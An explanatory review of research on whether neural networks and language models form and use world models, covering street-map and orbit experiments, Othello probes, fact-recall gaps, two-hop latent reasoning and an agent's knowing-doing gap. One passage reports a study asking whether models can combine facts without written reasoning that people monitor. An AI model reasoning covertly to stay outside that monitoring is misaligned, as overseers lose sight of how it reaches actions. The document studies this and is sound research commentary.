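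The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of journeys that were not in their training data. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one in 97% of cases. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that could not exist, such as one that ran east although the network labelled it north-west, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

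### Whether the same state has the same future

Checking whether each step is legal would not have revealed the problem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and a thousand rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

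The paper's two metrics therefore use longer continuations. Suppose a guard turns the key of an unlocked door twice in one story and never touches it in another. The door ends up unlocked in both, so the same events can follow. The compression metric tests whether the network accepts the same continuations after two such stories. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The score is roughly the share of pairs for which the test finds no difference.

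The distinction metric takes two histories that lead to different states, such as one turn of the key and two. Let A be the set of continuations that are possible after the first history but not the second, and B the shortest of these, which contain no shorter member of A. Write W for the real world and m for the network. Then

precision = |B_m ∩ A_W| / |B_m|

recall = |B_W ∩ A_m| / |B_W|

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

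In the detour test, each direction the network proposed had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal one. The network then had to find its way from the new position.

| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall | Valid routes: no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
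| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes average about 40 directions, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each direction, about a third of them would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount, which suggests that the first network failed almost every time it encountered a detour. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half its directions. It therefore handled detours well despite its compression score of 0.50 and the incoherence of its implied map.

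The metrics also penalise some networks that may contain an accurate map. A network trained on shortest routes learns that taxis rarely make certain legal turns, and may give those turns a probability below the 1% threshold just because they are rare. If a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another, that counts as a compression failure. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and the detour test doesn't depend on a threshold.

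The probe's success is not evidence of an unused map either, because a network can represent its current intersection without representing which streets lead on from there. Running the probe just after a detour would help. If it still found the right intersection while the network proposed an impossible turn, the researchers could rule out that the network had lost track of its location. They could then check whether the network predicted the legal turns at that intersection when it arrived by an ordinary route.

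Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

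### What a network assumes when it learns something new

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks extrapolate from a few examples. They fine-tuned a trained network, which means training it further, on a small set of examples D whose answers depended only on the state of the world. They repeated this with many random sets and measured two quantities:

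R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) is the network's answer to x after fine-tuning on D. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and E is an average over pairs of inputs and sets of examples. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, meaning that it gives the same answer to inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states.

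The prison stories are an example with two states, locked and unlocked, and four inputs. The guard locks the door with a key in the first story, bolts it in the second, unlocks it with a key in the third, and leaves it unlocked in the fourth. For each task, the researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, but shows the network only the labels of the second and third stories. These two stories differ both in whether the door is locked and in whether they mention a key, so the network can extrapolate from either difference.

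| Label for locked, unlocked | Answers if it extrapolates from the lock | Answers if it extrapolates from the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

A network that extrapolates from the lock has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5. It can't get a higher D-IB, because the two states have the same label in half the tasks. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. A network that extrapolates from the key has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, so both measures are necessary.

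### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's explanation. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999.

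When the researchers fine-tuned the model on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it extrapolated poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law of gravitation.

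This test was partly unfair to the network, because a light planet's orbit doesn't depend on its own mass, so the network couldn't infer that mass from the planet's positions. The comparison method that recovered Newton's law was given the true masses. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The missing masses don't explain the whole failure, though. In a separate test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. A network trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses also failed, giving F ∝ m₁/eʳ instead of Newton's law.

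In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as two random words. After training, a linear probe on the vectors for these tokens recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't work out distances, let alone forces. But they probed only the vectors at the network's input, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that it represented positions precisely in some form in later layers.

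They then trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with added noise to stop small errors from accumulating. When the networks were given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When the networks were given only two positions, which are enough to estimate a planet's location and velocity, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.9. The networks with the longer context made better predictions.

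A network that has and uses Kepler's world model would still fail a test for Newton's. The result also supports the argument that networks learn whatever structure helps most with their training task. But it doesn't show that the two-position network uses force, because Liu and colleagues used only probes. To test this, researchers could double the decoded force and see whether the predicted path bends more sharply.

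### Language models that can state Newton's law

General-purpose language models offer a better test of unused knowledge, because they can state Newton's law of gravitation when asked. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 time steps and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked the models to predict the force at the rest. Most of their predictions for five solar systems were poor, and the formulas fitted to the predictions did not match Newton's law.

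However, the prompt labelled the values "outcomes" and never identified them as forces, so the models had to infer what the numbers measured. The data may not have helped much. In the paper's example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes so little that the force rises by only about 11% over 450 steps. Many formulas would therefore fit ten values almost equally well.

The experiment shows at most that these models didn't recognise that Newton's law applied to unlabelled numbers. Telling the models in one sentence that the outcomes were gravitational forces would have made it far more informative. If accuracy then rose sharply, the models would fit the "used only when elicited" row of the earlier table of networks. If it didn't, they might still have identified the right law but miscalculated some of the hundreds of values.

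### Why a low score fits both explanations

A network that doesn't represent the lock would get low scores because it can't extrapolate from it. A network that represents the lock perfectly would get the same low scores if it extrapolated from the key instead, which may happen if the key is easier to use during fine-tuning.

A transformer trained on Othello games had clearly learned something useful about the board that its low R-IB and D-IB scores didn't reflect. Vafa and colleagues found that it scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while the same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, training on 20 million games had not made the network rely more on the state of the board when generalising. Yet other researchers had decoded the board almost perfectly from a similar network, and had changed its moves by editing its representation of the board. In Vafa and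 colleagues' own transfer test, predicting whether there were more black or white discs, the trained network reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the predicted board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks may have represented only as much of the board as the task required, or fine-tuning may have used a rough summary when a more exact board was also available.

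To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need to probe and edit the state in the same network that got the low score, before it can learn anything from fine-tuning, and then repeat the edit on the new task.

| Probe for the state | Editing the state on the old task | Editing it on the new task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, even with several encodings | – | – | No accurate world model |
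| Succeeds | Changes answers | No effect | Present, but inert for the new task |
| Succeeds | Changes answers | Changes answers, which are still often wrong | Used badly or mixed with rules of thumb |
| Succeeds | No effect | No effect | Inert for both, or the edit missed the representation |

None of the studies above made all these measurements on one network, so their results can't show how many of the failures came from unused world models.

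### No world models, or partial ones

Marcus argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models never form proper world models. Marcus defines a world model as a stable internal record of a set of things that the system keeps up to date, such as a chess program's record of the board. In one example, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. In another, o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its king from check.

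The queen example is weaker support for this view than it seems. ChatGPT could state the rule, so it may have failed to track the knight's position, or it may have tracked it but failed to apply the rule. Only the first failure would mean that it lacked a world model of the board. Asking for the location of every piece just before the illegal move would help distinguish the two. Marcus also looks for explicit data structures like those in ordinary software, which excludes almost any neural network. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allows a world model to be spread across activations. Even so, Marcus accepts the Othello network as a solid case.

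Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, is more guarded, concluding in February 2025 that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the finding that linear probes can read the Othello board, and failed. But Mitchell also cites a 2024 report by student researchers, who found that the network seems to work out the board from a "bag of heuristics", or many local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Single rules can be wrong or contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions well by adding many circles, and doubts that such a network could adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

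At least in Othello, a network can have both a bag of heuristics and a world model, although Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* presents the heuristics as what networks have instead of world models. The network can use many local rules to compute the board and then use the board to choose its moves. Its board would be accurate except in the rare positions where the rules don't agree with the game.

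This fits the third position, that language models have partial, local world models, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also think likely. For example, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* suggests that a model may follow who is doing what in a story but have little causal knowledge about the wider world. If this position is right, some failures on new tasks occur because the tasks fall outside what the model's world model covers. Better prompts will do little to fix these failures, but may fix others on very similar tasks.

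### Pulleys and mazes

Behavioural tests of language models also give mixed results. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, used pulley systems, which psychologists use to study how people mentally simulate machines. They gave versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus the code for drawing each system and asked for its mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. GPT-4o did best but was right only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. The models' estimates rose with the true value, largely because they gave higher numbers to systems with more pulleys, a rule of thumb that fails when some pulleys only redirect the rope.

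Robertson and Wolff then asked the models which of two systems had the greater mechanical advantage. When one worked and the other had the same parts scattered at random, the models chose the working one 81% of the time. In another test, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had to compare a working system with one whose parts were connected but transferred no force to the weight. Their accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. They could tell a connected system from scattered parts but apparently couldn't follow the force along the rope, which suggests that their world model is missing or very rough.

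In their explanations for the test with scattered parts, the models typically described both systems as if they worked, even when they chose correctly. Something in the code had influenced their answers without appearing in their stated reasons, so a model's explanation is an unreliable guide to what it has represented.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested four models from 2025 on small mazes. When the maze was given as a list of connected cells on a five-by-five grid, prompting the models to reason step by step hardly changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy, which went from 32% to 30%, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0% to 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 8% to 86%. These last two models could therefore solve most of the mazes but didn't do so by default. They may have had a procedure for finding the route that they didn't run. The experiment doesn't show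 that they had already represented the route before they reasoned.

Accuracy was much lower when the same mazes appeared as grids of characters, and Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust spatial world model. But the four models' best scores in this format were suspiciously similar, at 30% to 38% on five-by-five mazes and 14% to 16% on seven-by-seven ones. A shared problem with the test, such as confusion over how to number rows and columns, could have limited all four models' scores. The scoring also required an exact match with one stored route, although some mazes had several valid routes. The researchers acknowledge that the models may encode the maze's structure but fail to use it consistently.

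### Newer models in worlds with altered physics

Later tests require much more than filling in forces. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) put eleven models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar force laws, told them that the physics might differ from ours, and let them run experiments. To pass, a model had to submit both a law that predicted new motion accurately and a correct explanation. The strongest models passed about half of the 22 worlds, but consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, so even in recent models, accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct explanation.

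In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let twelve models push, throw and build things in a simulated room without telling them that its physics was unusual or that they should look for a law. In one room, a ball that had stopped began to move again for no obvious reason. GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned test to investigate and found the law, while Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

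Overall, GPT-6-Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did both. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to find a law and gave it a clue about the room, its success rate rose to 28.6%, so some of its failures came from not looking for a law it could have found. It still failed in more than 70% of runs with this help. Most of these failures happened because it had not identified the full law, so it had no complete world model to use.

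## Facts that frontier models store but fail to recall

Unused knowledge is easier to study with stored facts than with hidden laws of physics, which a model may never have found. Researchers can first get a model to produce a fact under favourable conditions, then check whether it produces the same fact when simply asked. This requires no access to activations, so it works on production models. The largest such study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tests 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and covers about 4.5 million answers.

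### One fact and ten questions

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the ten questions about this fact test whether a model has stored it. In one, the model gets the opening of the band's Wikipedia article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue the text. In the other, it gets the same passage and a question asking for the bassist's name. The passage resembles what the model read in training, so it should make recall as easy as possible.

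Four questions omit the passage. Two ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three former members of Friends Again. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with them. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, with and without thinking, and a grader model marked the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, without thinking. It counts as known only if the model passes all four open questions without the passage.

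Suppose a model continues the passage correctly seven times out of eight, so the fact counts as encoded. Without the passage, the model names Paterson six times out of eight for both wordings, but it names the band five times for one wording and three times for the other. The last score is below half, so the model passes three of the four questions and the fact does not count as known. If thinking raises that score above half and the other scores stay above half, the fact falls under "recall with thinking". Otherwise, it is a recall failure.

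### Full shelves and missing keys

The study sorts facts into five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
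| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%.) Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall about one fact in nine, and GPT-5 about one in eight. Newer models have since replaced both, but a later release isn't always better at this, as GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

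The encoding rate is so high partly because the tested facts come from Wikipedia, a standard source of training data. Models would probably have encoded far fewer facts from a company's internal documents or a recent scientific paper.

The study concludes from the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But the smallest model had stored only 14% of the facts and failed to recall nine tenths of those, even with thinking. The largest had stored 76% and failed to recall about four tenths of those. A larger Gemma model therefore has more stored facts that it can't recall, but it can recall a greater share of what it has stored.

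Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. This fits the argument from training incentives, since a rare fact appears in few training contexts and training puts little pressure on the model to learn to produce it in others.

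Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question requires no reasoning. The study's preferred explanation is that the model writes related material into the context as it thinks, and this prompts the stored fact, much as the Wikipedia passage does. Models trained to think gave the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts when they did so, which suggests that thinking doesn't just make answers more varied until a right one turns up by luck. Gemma models, which had no such training and reasoned only because the prompt told them to, produced at least one right answer more often but became less consistent. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded, which is evidence against the idea that models infer the answers from other facts, since inference should help with those facts too.

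### One success against four

The definition of "known" is deliberately stricter than the definition of "encoded". A fact needs at least one success out of two to count as encoded, but four out of four to count as known. This difference alone could produce a large gap, even if the model had no trouble recalling facts. Suppose a model passes every kind of question 80% of the time, with or without a passage, and its failures are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41% of them.

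Real failures overlap, because a fact that is hard to recall in one wording is usually hard in another. The published rates for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much the definitions matter. Without thinking, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Out of 100 encoded facts, that gives:

| | Passed both reverse questions | Failed at least one reverse question |
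|---|---|---|
| **Passed both direct questions** | 65 | 18 |
| **Failed at least one direct question** | 9 | 8 |

The headline gap is the 35 facts outside the top left cell. The encoding questions run only in the direct direction, from band to bassist, so a fair comparison should leave out the reverse questions. This reduces the gap to 17 facts, so about half of the original gap comes from also requiring the model to reverse the fact. The model had trouble in both directions with only eight facts, and even for some of those it may have answered one wording of the question correctly.

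The remaining 17 still come from comparing one success out of two with two out of two. Counting a fact as known when the model passes either direct question would remove this imbalance. The researchers ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between the wordings, but two wordings can have the same success rate even if the model fails on different facts with each. Chance also matters near the cut-off, since a model that answers a question correctly 55% of the time would fail to get more than half of eight answers right in about half of tests.

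Faulty questions also lower measured recall more than measured encoding, because one bad question is enough for a fact to be classed as unknown. The researchers removed 43 facts with bad questions, then checked 50 of the remaining facts that three of four leading models had answered incorrectly. They found three errors, so faulty questions can explain only a small part of the gap between encoding and recall.

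The main findings don't depend on the cut-off. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers required a score above 0.99 instead of 0.5, and at every cut-off they tried, more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. But "encoded" means a model can produce a fact after reading about a hundred words of closely related text, and a user who had that text would rarely need to ask the question.

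### The same fact backwards

Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to answer what B is. Researchers call this failure of latent learning the reversal curse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the questions were reversed.

In the multiple-choice versions, though, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The researchers conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. This doesn't follow, because a model that stores only the association from band to bassist could also answer correctly. When "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall that band's bassist and check whether the name matches the question. The question itself also rules out one of the wrong options, "Friends Again".

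The same process could explain why thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two. A model that writes down some Scottish bands of the 1980s has made its own list of options and can check each one by asking the direct question. On this account, the model stores the fact and can reach it, but only by writing.

### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

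Such tests can find only knowledge that some prompt brings out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for knowledge in the activations of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). It tested them with roughly 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represented a musician.

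They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question with a set of right answers A and a set of plausible wrong answers B, and a method S that gives each answer a score,

K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of all pairs), where a is in A and b is in B

Knowledge of the question is perfect when K = 1. Changing only the scoring method allows a direct comparison between what a model expresses and what its activations contain. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scoring methods. Two use the probability that the model would write the answer, with or without a correction for length. The third uses the probability that the model agrees when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe that uses the model's activations after the question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

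For example, Gemma 2 was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of agreeing that it is correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
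| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When the score is the model's probability of writing the answer, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. The probe scores both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1.

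The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. That gap is relative, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The average is a poor guide to other models, especially frontier models, because the gap varied so much among three models of similar size.

For each question, the researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other form of the correct answer had appeared and that the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

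These answers would improve accuracy if a model could find them. Choosing each model's most likely next word at each step gave 21% accuracy on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 24%, and adding the missing correct answers to the samples raised it to 32%.

### What the probe may add

A trained probe could in principle learn facts that the model doesn't store. It can't have memorised the test answers, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. Halving the training set made little difference.

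The probe could still have learned shortcuts. In training, the right answers were those to which the model assigned the highest probability, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling. A probe could separate these by detecting likely answers, but it would rank an answer that the model never gives near the bottom rather than at the top. A more serious possibility is that the probe detects real names. The dataset's answer to a question about a book is always a real author, while the model's wrong answers may include invented or garbled names. A probe that ranked real authors higher would often put the right answer first without any information about who wrote the book. To check, researchers could add the author of a different book and count how often the probe ranks that name first.

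The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while the external methods did not. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat *every* external method, but the researchers could test only three. A few worked examples in the prompt, or some fine-tuning, might improve the model's own judgements of proposed answers. Those judgements were already much better than the probabilities it assigned to writing the answers, especially in Llama, so part of what looks like hidden knowledge is an ability to recognise answers, which the model can show when asked in the right way.

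The probe also reads the activations only after the proposed answer has entered the prompt. Seeing "Volvo Buses" may trigger recall of what that company makes when the question alone did not. If so, the model stores the fact in its weights, but its activations held no representation of the right answer, inert or otherwise, when it wrote "BMW". Probing the activations at the end of the question, before any answer appears, would show whether the representation had already formed.

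### Two facts in a single step

Some questions require two stored facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed it and that Lennon married Yoko Ono. A model that reasons before answering can write "John Lennon" and then recall his spouse, but one that must answer immediately has to do both steps in order within a single pass through its layers.

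Good scores on such questions can be misleading, because a model may have seen the song's title and Ono's name together so often that it can answer without the intermediate step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

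Models often get multi-step questions wrong even when they can answer each step separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, identified 1,029 two-step questions for which Llama 3 8B could answer each step on its own. The model got 420 of the full questions wrong, or 41%. For three-step and four-step questions selected the same way, the failure rate was 59%. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

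*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation based on the order of the layers. Suppose a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall his spouse. If it identifies him by layer 12, but the weights that supply his spouse are in layer 8, the computation has already passed those weights and can't go back to use them.

The main evidence comes from a technique called back-patching, which copies activations from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the rest of the network. The weights that store the second fact can then process the intermediate name. In six Llama and Pythia models, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures on questions where the model knew both facts.

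However, Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if *any* combination of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations of a later and an earlier layer, so some right answers may appear by luck. A stronger test would choose one combination using some questions and apply it to others. They also measured the layer at which the intermediate name could first be read from the activations. If the failures occurred because the name appeared too late, it should appear at a later layer in failures than in successes. It did so in four of the six models, by between 0.2 and 3 layers on average, but appeared slightly earlier in the other two. In Llama 3 8B, the name was readable in 46% of successes and 46% of failures.

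Longer chains fit the account less well. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name at layer 5.6. In two-step questions, the intermediate name came first, as expected. They suggest that models recall many related facts at once in early layers and select among them later. Both studies read the activations by inserting them into a new prompt and having the model describe them, which can add computation missing from the original run. The model may therefore not have reached the answer by the layer where it first became readable.

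### Married to Hay, born in Showing

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) contains the most direct test of the layer account. People can monitor what a model writes, so the researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Truthful AI, wanted to know whether models have to write out their reasoning.

Researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-step questions and answers about 450 other couples, so the models had plenty of examples of how to combine two facts. Afterwards, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing first, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance.

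If facts were stored in random layers and their order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of these questions correctly, because half of the marriages would be in an earlier layer than the matching birthplace by luck. The researchers also forced this order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into the first 12 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12. Accuracy stayed near chance. In another attempt, they trained the model's tenth layer to represent the spouse's name, but this didn't carry over to new couples.

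Balesni and colleagues suspect that the activations that lead the model to write "Hay" are not in a form that later layers can use to look up the next fact. The model learns to produce "Hay" as the answer to a question about Russ, and separately learns to start from "Hay" when asked about a birthplace. Writing the name solves the problem because the name then re-enters the network as an ordinary input. If they are right, the model has an accurate representation that it can use to write the name but not to look up the next fact, although nobody has yet shown this by intervention.

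The models had some success at combining two facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and Llama 3 8B also had some success when one of the facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught it the favourite programming languages of fictional people, among other things, then asked who created each person's favourite language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it would have answered roughly 65% of the two-step questions correctly, but it answered only about 20% correctly. The researchers could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference, and they warn that a total failure on invented facts may come from the artificial training.

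None of these experiments used a 2026 model, and the rates they found probably overstate the problem today. Tests on real-world questions in the same study suggested that the gap between immediate and written answers might be shrinking as models grow. GPT-6.1-Terra's success at applying a rule to a hidden grid in a one-word answer is consistent with this.

### Facts as parts of a world model

Each stored fact is part of a world model, but a world model, like a map, is useful because of how its facts fit together. Someone who can read a map that puts Leeds north of Sheffield can also see that Sheffield is south of Leeds, and can combine this with other facts on the map to plan a route. A failure to recall Bobby Paterson therefore shows that a language model can't retrieve one fact, but is only weak evidence about whether it has a world model.

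Reversed and two-step questions come closer to testing structure, since they ask for relations that follow from the stored facts. But failing them is harder to interpret than failing to recall a single fact. The model may have a connected structure that it can't use in one direction, or only separate entries, each tied to the wording and order in which it learned them. The studies of stored facts show that the entries exist, but not that anything connects them before the model starts to write.

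A model that can name every parent in a family but can't immediately name someone's grandmother may represent that relationship without using it, or it may never have combined the facts. Thinking can fix the answer in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by checking whether thinking helps.

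## Agents that have the right picture and act against it

Language models that act as agents often write out their reasoning before each action, such as placing an order or calling a tool, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the action. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right judgement and how often it acts on it. Researchers can measure this gap in frontier models without reading activations, but a gap does not always mean that the model failed to use an accurate picture. The model may have carried out its decision incorrectly, pursued a different goal from the one researchers assumed, or acted cautiously. Its written reasoning may also not reflect the computation that produced the action.

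### Working out the right button and pressing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a simple game. A room has several coloured buttons, and each pays a random reward around its own unknown average. The player has 50 presses, and has to choose between pressing the button that has paid best so far and trying others. A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

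score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. An untried button has n = 0 and therefore an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before it repeats one.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. In its working, the model gave the right button the highest score 87% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 89% according to its appendix. But in those cases it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried.

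By the paper's definitions, a greedy choice is a mistake only while some button is untried, so most of the gap consists of failures to try something new. Identifying the right button is also easy then, because the model only has to write that untried buttons have infinite scores.

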